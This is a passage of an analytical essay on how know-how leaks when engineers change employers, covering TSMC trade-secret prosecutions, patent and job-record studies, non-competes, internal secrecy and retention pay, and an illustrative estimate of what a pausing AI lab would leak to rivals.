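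Investigators searched Lo's home that month. They took away several boxes and found a substantial amount of confidential material about processes still under development, according to unnamed industry sources cited by Liberty Times and summarised in TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced-Node Materials Reportedly Found at Lo’s Residence Amid Controversial Intel Hire* (2025). By March 2026 the authorities had opened a formal investigation and completed a first round of evidence collection, according to The Mainstream's *Former TSMC executive investigated over alleged leak of advanced chip technology* (2026). Zafar's *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (2026) reports that the authorities had begun seizing Lo's shares and property by July. Neither the lawsuit nor the investigation appears to have led to a public ruling by early December 2026.

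It is too early to look for an effect on Intel's chips, because a new process takes years to develop. If the newspaper's sources are right about the material at Lo's home, even an engineer with his experience may have wanted documents to supplement his memory.

Another TSMC case supports the same conclusion. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a supplier of chipmaking machines, and wanted to help his new employer win orders for TSMC's most advanced production lines. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops so he could photograph the screens with his phone, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). The photographs covered 2 nm processes and test results. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to open files he had no permission to see. In July 2026 Taiwan's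 Supreme Court rejected both men's appeals, making their prison sentences of ten and six years final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

Chen Li-ming had worked at TSMC, but he still took serious risks to get current data. His memory was evidently not enough, either because it lacked detail or because TSMC's technology had changed since he left.

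### Patents as traces of learning

Economists and management researchers study many job moves to find out what knowledge a typical hire brings. They can't observe knowledge directly, so they need records of something that changes when knowledge moves.

Patents are one way to track whether know-how moves with an engineer. Each patent lists its inventors and its owner, so if an engineer appears on one company's patents until 1995 and on another's from 1997, she has probably changed jobs. Patents also cite the earlier patents they build on. If her new employer starts to cite her earlier work more often, it has probably learned from her.

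Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu used this method in *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), a study of semiconductor engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones. They asked when a move was more likely to be followed by a transfer of knowledge, and found three conditions:

- The hiring company depended less on its own earlier technology.
- The engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew.
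- The engineer worked outside the company's core areas.

A newly hired engineer has more to teach and meets less resistance in a weaker department than in the company's strongest one, where her colleagues may already know most of what she knows and be used to their own methods.

Patents are a flawed measure of how know-how moves. Patent examiners add some of the citations, so a company may never have read the patent it cites. Engineers who never patent anything don't appear in the data, and patents capture tacit knowledge only indirectly. The method would work especially badly for AI labs, because a patent has to disclose the invention and labs prefer to keep their training recipes secret.

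The order of events can also mislead. A company that decides to enter a new field will hire engineers from that field and start citing its patents. Those citations would have increased somewhat even without outside hires.

### Sales and AI workers' former employers

Job records cover far more people than patents do. Companies such as Revelio Labs assemble them from online professional profiles, which list a person's employers, job titles and dates. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to study 3,502 listed American companies. They counted people as AI workers if their job titles or descriptions contained certain keywords, and found about 1.2 million.

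They calculated an "AI pool" for each company. This was the average share of staff working on AI at the firms it had hired AI workers from, weighted by the number of AI workers hired from each. A company that hired three AI workers from a firm where 10 percent of staff worked on AI, and one from a firm where 2 percent did, would have a pool of 8 percent. They then tested whether companies with larger pools had higher sales than others in the same industry with similar capital, materials and staff.

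Companies with a larger pool did sell more, but the effect was small. Wang and colleagues put the pool's contribution to output at around 0.5 percent, which in their model means that a company with twice the pool sells about 0.35 percent more. The same estimate for ordinary IT workers is usually 2 to 3 percent, but there are about ten times as many of them. After adjusting for that, they conclude that each AI worker brings two to three times as much as an ordinary IT worker. They also cite an earlier estimate by Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt that a company hiring from firms with heavy IT investment gains 20 to 30 percent of what those firms earn from the investment.

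The main difficulty is that a well-run company may both sell more and attract better recruits from good employers. Wang and colleagues compared companies within an industry but did not restrict the comparison to changes within one company over time, which leaves this possibility open. To address it, they looked for influences on hiring that should not otherwise affect sales, including how strictly the recruits' home states enforce non-competes. The effect stayed positive but became so much larger that they drew conclusions only about its direction. The method is also open to doubt because California doesn't enforce non-competes and has many of the best AI workers, so companies that recruit there may differ in other ways from those that don't.

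Wang and colleagues also report that the benefit came mainly from hiring people out of "flat" organisations, which have few ranks and where AI workers take on a wider range of tasks. Their measure of flatness makes this hard to accept. They divided a firm's number of employees by its number of ranks, which they capped at 12. A corporation with 60,000 employees and 12 ranks therefore scores 5,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and three ranks scores 20. The result may mean only that recruits from large companies are more useful.

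### Who hires from whom

Li, Zheng and colleagues published a broader study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, in October 2026, using about 535 million job records from 58 countries. They mapped AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company's position in the network with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts AI workers from other high-scoring companies.

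When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its enterprise value was about 2.3 percent higher the following year. Enterprise value is roughly the market value of a company's shares plus its net debt. The estimate comes from 3,329 companies and adjusts for their assets and the size of their AI and other staff. Li and colleagues also matched each company whose position had improved unusually sharply with a similar company whose position had not. Over the next few years, the first group became about 10 percent more valuable than the second. The two groups' values had followed similar paths before the improvement.

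That comparison weakens but can't remove the objection that the successful companies were already pulling ahead. Suppose a company privately decides to spend billions on a new AI product, and word gets out to researchers, who apply for jobs, and investors, who buy shares. A year later, the records show that the company hired well and then rose in value, although the plan caused both. Meta's recruiting in 2025, which came with far higher spending on data centres, would look much the same in such data.

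Li and colleagues raise this possibility, and some of their other results fit it. Sales rose after the sharp improvements, but they found no clear fall in costs relative to sales, and the evidence for higher profits was weak. Investors may have been paying for what they expected the company to do.

Both sets of job records also provide little evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies in those years, so neither study measured what they gained from hiring. The keywords identify anyone whose job involves AI, such as a bank employee who builds fraud detectors. The ten most central American companies in Li and colleagues' map for 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. Even if the average gain across such companies is small, a company could still gain a great deal by hiring one researcher who knows how a competitor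 trained its best model.

### Which conditions hold between frontier labs

The cases and statistics suggest several conditions under which a hiring lab gains more. One is that people move together. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda found that well-known stock analysts who changed employers alone performed worse for years afterwards, while those who brought colleagues showed no significant decline. The comparison may overstate the benefit of moving together, since an analyst whose colleagues will follow him is probably better to begin with. It also measures the analysts' own work, not what their new employers learned. Still, the finding plausibly applies to AI, because a training run needs people who understand the data, the code and the post-training, and each of them knows things that the others take for granted. Anthropic's founders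 and many of Meta's recruits moved with colleagues.

The hiring lab must also be able to use what it hears. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had. Frontier labs meet this condition better than almost any other employer. Their staff can recognise a useful remark and often test it on a small model within days, whereas a chipmaker may wait months for test wafers.

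Similar equipment also helps, and most labs train similar kinds of models on large clusters of specialised chips. But Google trains on chips of its own design while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's, and each lab has written its own training software. So a recruit may need to adjust her exact settings, but her knowledge of which data helped should carry over with little change.

These conditions make knowledge easier to use, but the findings of Song, Almeida and Wu suggest that similar labs also have less to learn from each other. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a researcher knows 100 useful things about post-training. A start-up might lack 90 of them but have the staff and chips to use only a fifth of those, so it would gain 18. A leading competitor might lack only 20 and be able to use four-fifths of them, so it would gain 16. A large lab that is strong in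 general but behind in post-training might lack 60 and be able to use four-fifths of them, so it would gain 48.

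## Non-competes, pay and internal secrecy as limits on leakage

A lab can do little about how much a competitor would gain from hiring one of its researchers, but it has more influence over whether she leaves, how much she knows by then and how soon she can start her next job. The table roughly rates the main measures.

| Measure | Files | Remembered facts | Tacit knowledge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
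| Non-compete or garden leave | Weak | Good if the facts age quickly | Weak | Resentment; pay for idle staff |
| Compartmentalisation | Good | Good | Weak | Slower research; fewer people who can spot a mistake |
| Monitoring and exit checks | Fairly good | None | None | Surveillance; false alarms |
| Retention pay | Good while she stays | Good while she stays | Good while she stays | Money; staff with a reason to keep quiet |
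| Entry controls at the hiring lab | Fairly good | Weak | None | Recruits kept away from the work they know best |

### Google DeepMind's non-competes

Google DeepMind is based in London but competes for staff with labs in California, where section 16600 voids non-competes. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that six-month non-competes were common at DeepMind in Britain, even among non-managerial engineers working on Gemini. Some senior researchers had year-long terms. Google said it used the clauses selectively.

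Some of the researchers drew their salaries while they waited, as people do on garden leave. Someone on garden leave is still an employee and owes her employer loyalty. A non-compete takes effect after the job ends, and British law, unlike French, German and Italian law, doesn't require the employer to pay her for that period.

British courts will not enforce a non-compete unless the employer shows that it is reasonable, and they would uphold one longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Few employees find out whether a court would enforce theirs, because the loser of a case generally pays the winner's costs. In a survey cited in the paper, about half the respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce a non-compete.

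DeepMind's clauses have annoyed some of its staff. In March 2025 Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that employees contacted him every week "in despair" about how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. According to TechSpot, he called the agreements an "abuse of power". He also said the employees asked him for jobs, which gave him an interest in the dispute.

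In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind employees, published an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to Сизов (2026) in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*. The letter's 22 signatories called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem" because no company wants to drop its restrictions while competitors keep theirs, Koopman (2026) reports in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*.

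Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation but gave no detail of how it would work (Crane, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, 2026). The options in the government's earlier working paper included a complete ban, a time limit, and a ban below a salary threshold. The competition authority prefers to combine a ban below the threshold with a time limit above it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). DeepMind's researchers probably earn far more than any such threshold, so only the time limit would help them.

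*City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) reports that finance and consulting lobby groups asked Burnham to reform non-compete clauses instead of abolishing them. A ban might also change less than the founders hope. *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) predicts that firms would use more garden leave instead. That would be better for the researcher, who would be paid, but it would protect DeepMind's secrets just as well. The government has said it will also look at long notice periods.

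*Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) still described the proposals as "upcoming" on November 5. Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reported that the Budget gave employers little clarity about them. No bill appears to have changed the law by early December 2026.

### How much a delay protects

Suppose a researcher remembers a data ratio that would be worth $10 million to a competitor today, and that its value halves every six months as other labs find the same ratio or move on to methods that don't need it. It would be worth $7.1 million after three months, $5 million after six and $2.5 million after a year. A year's delay would therefore remove three-quarters of the value. The three-month limit on non-competes that a previous British government announced in 2023, but never enacted, would have let DeepMind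 remove only 29 percent.

Nobody knows how quickly a lab's secrets lose value. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If secrets about efficient training lose value at that pace, about 35 percent of their value remains after a year. Some knowledge of what doesn't work may last longer, since it stays useful until somebody finds a way to make the failed approach work.

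Tacit knowledge probably ages much more slowly. If a researcher's judgement had a half-life of four years, it would keep 84 percent of its value after a year's leave. The hiring lab would still lose a year of her work, which may be its main concern.

Garden leave also cuts a departing employee off from new results, so her knowledge becomes more out of date each week. If she works through a long notice period instead, she keeps learning. A delay does little to protect files, because someone willing to break her contract can send a configuration file to her next employer on the first day of her leave.

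DeepMind's non-competes have not stopped its researchers from joining its closest competitors. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), 25 percent of those who left DeepMind's research and advanced engineering jobs in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The figures come from the data company Zeki, which uses public information. They cover DeepMind worldwide, including staff in California, where non-competes could not bind them, so they don't measure how many British researchers the clauses delayed or persuaded to stay.

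### What studies of non-competes found

The best-known argument against non-competes is by the law professor Ronald Gilson. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), he asked why Silicon Valley had pulled ahead of Route 128, the cluster of technology companies around Boston. He thought Silicon Valley's more open business culture, which others had credited for its success, depended on the law. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so Californian engineers carried what they knew from company to company. Each company lost some secrets and gained some of its neighbours'. Each would have preferred to keep its own engineers, but in Gilson's view the companies did better as a group because none could stop its engineers from joining a rival.

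The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two regions differ in more than employment law. Gilson also largely assumed that engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs unusually often. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested this with data on college-educated men. They found that those in the valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which points to state law and not just local culture. But they also found that outside computing, Californians changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, which suggests that the law alone isn't enough to make workers change jobs more often.

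Fallick and colleagues argue that job-hopping moves people quickly to whichever company has the best new idea, but also weakens each company's reason to pay for new knowledge. They worked out when the benefit outweighs the drawback and concluded that it probably does in computers but not in most other industries. In *In Silicon Valley job hopping contributes to innovation*, Rebitzer says that frequent moves make sense where technical uncertainty justifies many experiments, most of which may fail, and that elsewhere it is easier to design parts specifically to fit together.

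AI fits only half of the explanation. AI research has plenty of that uncertainty, but a lab usually has to adapt a new training method to its own data and software, whereas a computer maker could buy a better disk drive from another company and plug it in.

Later studies are also mixed. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study in which stronger enforcement led people to stay longer with their employers, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs, and a 2021 study in which stronger enforcement cut earnings by as much as 4 percent. But it cites other evidence that employers provide 14 percent more training in new skills where courts enforce non-competes to an average degree than where courts do not enforce them. The department finds no consensus on how non-competes affect innovation. According to a US estimate, a national ban would either leave research spending unchanged or reduce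 it by up to 8.1 percent.

That estimate came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law and had tried to impose such a ban. Its rule of May 2024 would have prohibited new non-competes from that September and voided most existing ones, except those of senior executives. A federal court in Texas held in Ryan v. FTC that the agency had no authority to issue the rule. Under new leadership, the FTC voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop its appeals. It removed the rule from the federal code on February 12, 2026, according to its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). The agency now targets individual employers, including a pet cremation company, as Morrison Foerster's *FTC Steps Up Targeted Enforcement Against Employee Noncompetes* describes. The ban would have changed little for AI researchers in California, who were already free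 to move.

The argument for non-competes is that a lab will run fewer expensive experiments if competitors can hire the people who know the results. This is reasonable in theory, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have spent many billions of dollars on research in California, where they cannot use non-competes. They might have spent even more with them, but the lack of them seems unlikely to have been a serious deterrent.

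The case for free movement also depends on faster progress in the field being good. People who think labs already build models faster than they can make them safe may count the extra speed as a harm. They would have to weigh that harm against the spread of safety methods, which researchers also carry with them when they change jobs.

### Compartmentalisation

The Department for Business and Trade expects that some employers would respond to a ban on non-competes by sharing less information internally. Labs in California, which has long banned non-competes, already do this. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to its most sensitive work. While it was developing o1, for example, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had permission to know about it. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview that Anthropic also limited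 how many people knew its most valuable training methods.

The effect of compartmentalisation depends on how many people know a given secret. Suppose 6 percent of a lab's researchers leave for competitors each year. If 200 of them know the secret, about 12 will take it with them. If only ten know it, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will leave for a competitor within the year (1 − 0.94^10, if they decide independently). Compartmentalisation therefore slows leaks considerably without stopping them, which may be enough for a fact that soon goes out of date. It protects tacit knowledge less, because an engineer can learn to recognise a failing training run without knowing where the data came from.

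Internal secrecy also slows research. Two teams may repeat the same failed experiment because neither can read the other's results, and an engineer who can't see the data mixture may spend weeks looking for the cause of a fault in post-training. The people who check a model's safety also need broad access. If they don't know what behaviour the lab rewarded, they will find it harder to guess how the model might cheat, and they can't object to plans they haven't heard about.

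In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI, complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns about risk. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but a risky training plan may be legal and so fall outside this protection. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further by protecting some staff at the largest developers who report catastrophic dangers, though neither law helps employees whose lab never told them about the danger.

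Labs also keep secrets from outsiders. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a tougher review of its research papers and a six-month embargo on some it considered strategically sensitive, the Financial Times first reported. According to Nolan, the rules made it especially hard to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products, the kind outside critics most need.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, links the rules to DeepMind's staffing problems. In the spring of 2023 the lab hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 for each one it lost. The embargo may have contributed to DeepMind's decline, since many people joined the lab to publish. But staff also told Nolan about large offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public,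 so it is unclear how much the embargo contributed.

### Monitoring and exit checks

Software can watch for unusual transfers and block some of them. A limit on how much data can leave the company's network works well for model weights. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which an engineer could not send out unnoticed. But a configuration file of a few kilobytes would pass through easily. To catch it, the lab has to track who opens which files and where they send them, and somebody has to read the alerts promptly.

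xAI's experience with Li suggests that the best time to review a departing employee's transfers is the day she resigns. The lab can also close her accounts and collect her devices while she still has reason to cooperate. These steps cost far less than a lawsuit, and Apple's trouble with Liu shows that missing even one can have serious consequences.

Strict exit checks can encourage concealment. If a lab escorts employees out as soon as they name a competitor as their next employer, others will learn not to say where they are going, and anyone who wants files will copy them before resigning. The lab also loses the two weeks' notice in which departing employees would have explained their unfinished work to colleagues.

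Monitoring creates records that can themselves leak. Meta recorded its US employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models, rather than to prevent theft. It paused the programme in June 2026 after a security lapse let workers across the company see private conversations and performance information, according to Kahn (2026), *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. Staff had already objected to the programme on privacy grounds. Detailed surveillance may also discourage employees from collecting evidence of safety problems, because a security team can mistake this for preparing to leave with secrets.

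### Pay that depends on staying

Retention pay is the only measure that protects tacit knowledge well, because the researcher keeps using that knowledge for the same lab. The lab usually grants her shares that vest, or become hers in stages, if she stays. If she receives $12 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after one, she gives up $9 million. A competitor that wants her badly enough can pay her that amount, so the grant makes hiring her more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

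Google has given some DeepMind researchers stock awards that vest faster than usual, to compete with offers from Meta. Faster vesting makes each year at Google worth more, but it also leaves researchers with less unvested stock to forfeit if they leave later. Kahn thinks Noam Shazeer and John Jumper probably received such awards. In June 2026, Shazeer left for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic, within days of each other. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license technology from Shazeer's start-up and bring him back.

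Neither man explained his decision publicly. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper several times, doubts that money was the main reason and suspects that Jumper saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. If so, a larger grant would not have kept him.

Shares can also keep critics quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to disparage the company. After Vox revealed this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares. Even without such a clause, a researcher who expects several million dollars next year has a reason not to annoy the people who decide whether she keeps her job.

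### What a hiring lab can keep out

OpenAI asks recruits to sign a promise, but a hiring lab can do more. It can block recruits' personal storage accounts on its machines and tell interviewers to stop a candidate who starts describing unpublished methods. It can keep a recruit away from the project closest to her old one for a few months, much as Alsup's order kept Levandowski away from lidar. If it records its own experiments carefully, it can also prove later that it found a data ratio by itself.

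These controls work fairly well on files. They do little to stop a recruit from using what she remembers, because she can steer her colleagues away from a bad idea without explaining why. Keeping her off her own subject would prevent that, but her new lab would also lose the skill it hired her for and may lawfully use. Few labs will accept that for long in a field where a few months matter so much.

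Checking recruits also carries a legal risk, because a hiring lab's liability can depend on what it knew. Uber's own report on Levandowski's devices later helped Waymo's case. If a lab searches a recruit's laptop and finds a rival's configuration file, it can no longer claim ignorance. It then has to keep the file away from its engineers and may have to withdraw the job offer. A lab that doesn't search avoids finding such a file, at least until the rival sues and demands to see its records.

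## What a pausing lab would hand to its competitors

A lab that stops training its next model gives its competitors time to catch up. It may also lose researchers who would rather keep building, and they would take some of its know-how with them. That could speed up the companies that carry on, which matters to anyone who wants a single lab to pause. The size of the effect depends on how many more people leave because of the pause, and on how much they know that earlier leavers have not already passed on.

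### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. On November 30 its chief executive published an essay announcing a delay of at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that labs had to slow down.

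*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the passage about the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to work that included alignment.

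The six-week delay holds up one training run while Anthropic's other research continues, so it slows the company by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

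In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

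One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether even the pretraining delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be about to spend its computing power on post-training anyway. Another reader answered that someone inside would probably expose such a public false claim. If the first reader is right, most of Anthropic's researchers are doing the work they expected, and the delay gives them little reason to leave.

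### Whether a pause would make researchers leave

People who specialise in large training runs need large training runs to work on. Kahn suspected that the prospect of better science drew John Jumper to Anthropic, and a lab that halts training takes that prospect away. The people most likely to leave Anthropic are the 100 or more it moved to alignment work. Some may welcome the change, but others may prefer to do their old jobs at another lab, and competitors most want to know about the subjects they used to work on.

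A pause could also make retention pay less effective. Before its shares began trading, Anthropic filed a prospectus (an S-1). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to improve AI. If investors believe that, a long pause would lower the share price, and a competitor could pay less to replace the unvested shares a researcher forfeits by leaving. Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but a month later Anthropic did slow down alone, by only six weeks.

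A reputation for responsible practices may instead help a lab recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, and he gives no figures. He was also describing responsible practices in general rather than a pause, and he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

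Many researchers want the field to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some wanted the companies to stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. A pause might persuade such people to stay and attract others who share their view.

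Anthropic may already have lost at least one safety-minded employee by moving too fast. Coxon joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety and later resigned. The State of AI reports that he called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving.

But researchers who want a slowdown may not want their own employer to stop alone. The July statement notes that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Shengjia Zhao, a Meta recruit who signed it, added that pacing works only if it is international. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a lab pausing by itself would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. A researcher who accepts that argument might support a joint pause and still leave a lab that paused on its own.

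A joint pause would also remove much of the reason to leave. If every leading lab stopped large training runs, a researcher could not return to that work by changing employers, and her new employer could not use her knowledge in such a run. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

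Nobody appears to have measured how a pause affects resignations, and five days after Amodei's announcement it was too early to count any at Anthropic. A pause could also reduce the number of people who leave.

### An estimate of the extra leak

The estimate below is an original illustration, not a published result, and most of its inputs are assumptions. It is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for any single figure it produces.

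Suppose a share *s* of a lab's technical staff know each of its secrets, and leavers are a random sample of the staff. The chance that one leaver does not know a particular secret is 1 − *s*, and the chance that none of *n* leavers knows it is (1 − *s*)^*n*. On average, then, *n* leavers together know this share of the secrets:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

But people leave whether or not a lab pauses. If *n*₀ people would have joined the rival anyway, only what the extra *n* leavers add counts against the pause. That added share, *A*, is what the larger group knows minus what the usual leavers know:

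*A* = (1 − *s*)^*n*₀ − (1 − *s*)^(*n*₀ + *n*)

To turn this share into time, multiply it by the part of the lab's lead that comes from know-how, then reduce the result for secrets the rival cannot use and for those that lose value before it can use them:

*G* = *L* × *A* × *u* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

*G* is how much sooner the rival reaches a given level of ability because of the extra departures.

| Input | Meaning | Starting value |
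|---|---|---|
| *s* | Share of staff who know each secret | 10% or 2% |
| *n*₀ | Usual leavers who join the rival | 10 |
| *n* | Extra leavers who join it because of the pause | 10 |
| *L* | Lead over the rival that comes from know-how | 3 months |
| *u* | Fraction of the leaked know-how that the rival can use | 0.5 |
| *t* | Time until the rival uses it | 3 months |
| *h* | Time in which a secret loses half its value | 6 months |

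If 10 percent of staff know each secret, the usual ten leavers together know 65 percent of the secrets. Twenty leavers know 88 percent, so the pause adds 23 percentage points. With a half-life of six months, the know-how keeps 71 percent of its value after three months. The rival therefore gains 3 × 0.23 × 0.5 × 0.71 months, or about 7 days.

If only 2 percent of staff know each secret, ten departing employees together know 18 percent of the secrets, and twenty know 33 percent. The pause then adds 15 percentage points, which is worth about 5 days.

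The next table varies the number of extra leavers and how widely the lab shares its secrets. The other inputs stay the same.

| Staff who know each secret | Secrets the 10 usual leavers know | Gain from 10 extra leavers | From 30 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 7 days | 11 days | 11 days |
| 2% | 18% | 5 days | 12 days | 23 days |
| 0.5% | 5% | 1.5 days | 4 days | 12 days |

If everyone Anthropic moved to other work joined the same competitor, about a hundred extra people would leave. That would be very unusual, and the competitor would still gain only 23 days if 2 percent of staff knew each secret.

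### What ordinary departures have already leaked

In the top row of the table, the gain stops growing after about 30 extra leavers because almost nothing is left to leak. The ten people who normally join the rival would already hand over 65 percent of the widely known secrets, worth about 21 days. Ten extra leavers would add only 7 days, because most of what they know would already have reached the rival.

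Ordinary departures reduce the gain from closely held secrets much less, from about 6 days to 5. Restricting access therefore protects a lab well against a few extra departures but less well against a mass exit. With 100 extra departures, a lab that tells each secret to 2 percent of its staff loses twice as much through the pause as one that tells 10 percent, because the first lab had more left to lose.

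When departures double (*n* = *n*₀), the added share is *x* − *x*², where *x* is the share of secrets that the usual leavers don't know. The added share is largest, at a quarter, when the usual leavers know exactly half the secrets. With the starting values for the other inputs, doubling the departures gains the rival at most about 8 days, however widely the lab shares its secrets.

The same arithmetic applies if a pause reduces departures. If five of the ten people who would usually leave stayed instead, the rival would gain about 3 fewer days of progress from closely held secrets, or about 8 fewer days from widely known ones.

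### How good the inputs are

No leading AI lab appears to publish its attrition rate, but Zeki's hiring data allow a rough estimate. Anthropic made 22 hires for each departure in 2025, so its staff grew by 21 for each person who left. If its technical staff doubled that year, departures equaled about 5 percent of its starting headcount, or nearly 10 percent if its staff tripled.

A quarter of the people who recently left DeepMind went to Anthropic, the most common destination. If a lab with 1,000 technical staff lost 5 percent of them a year, and a quarter of those went to its main competitor, that competitor would gain 12 or 13 people a year. Ten people is therefore close to a normal year's departures to that competitor, and ten extra would nearly double the total. Ten extra seems like a lot for a six-week delay, though perhaps not for a year-long halt.

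The estimate assumes that all the extra leavers join one company. Leavers do tend to join a small number of companies. Li and colleagues found that, among listed companies that hired any AI workers, the top tenth received 73 percent of those workers in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. If the leavers split evenly between two rivals, each rival would gain about 3 days from closely held secrets, but still nearly 8 days from widely known ones, because fewer of its usual recruits would have brought those already.

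The share of staff who know each secret is harder to estimate, since a lab that restricts access will not say how many people have it. Secrets also range from coding habits that nearly everyone knows to a data mixture that 20 people know, so the formula is wrong to treat all leavers as equally well informed. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) describes Noam Shazeer as a co-lead of Gemini, and *Google's Nobel-Winning AI Expert Departing for Anthropic* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Jumper had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind. Both men left without a pause to prompt them. If a leader like them knew half of the closely held secrets, his departure would give the rival about 13 days, as much as 34 ordinary leavers would.

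Amodei's essay provides an upper limit for the lead. He wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Those leads reflect computing power and data as well as know-how. If half of a three-month lead came from chips, the gain would fall by half, to between 2 and 4 days. A company nine months behind only because it lacked know-how would gain 14 to 22 days, but a company that far behind may be less able to use what it learns.

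The usable fraction depends on how similar the two labs' software, chips and models are. If it were four-fifths instead of a half, the gain would increase to between 8 and 12 days.

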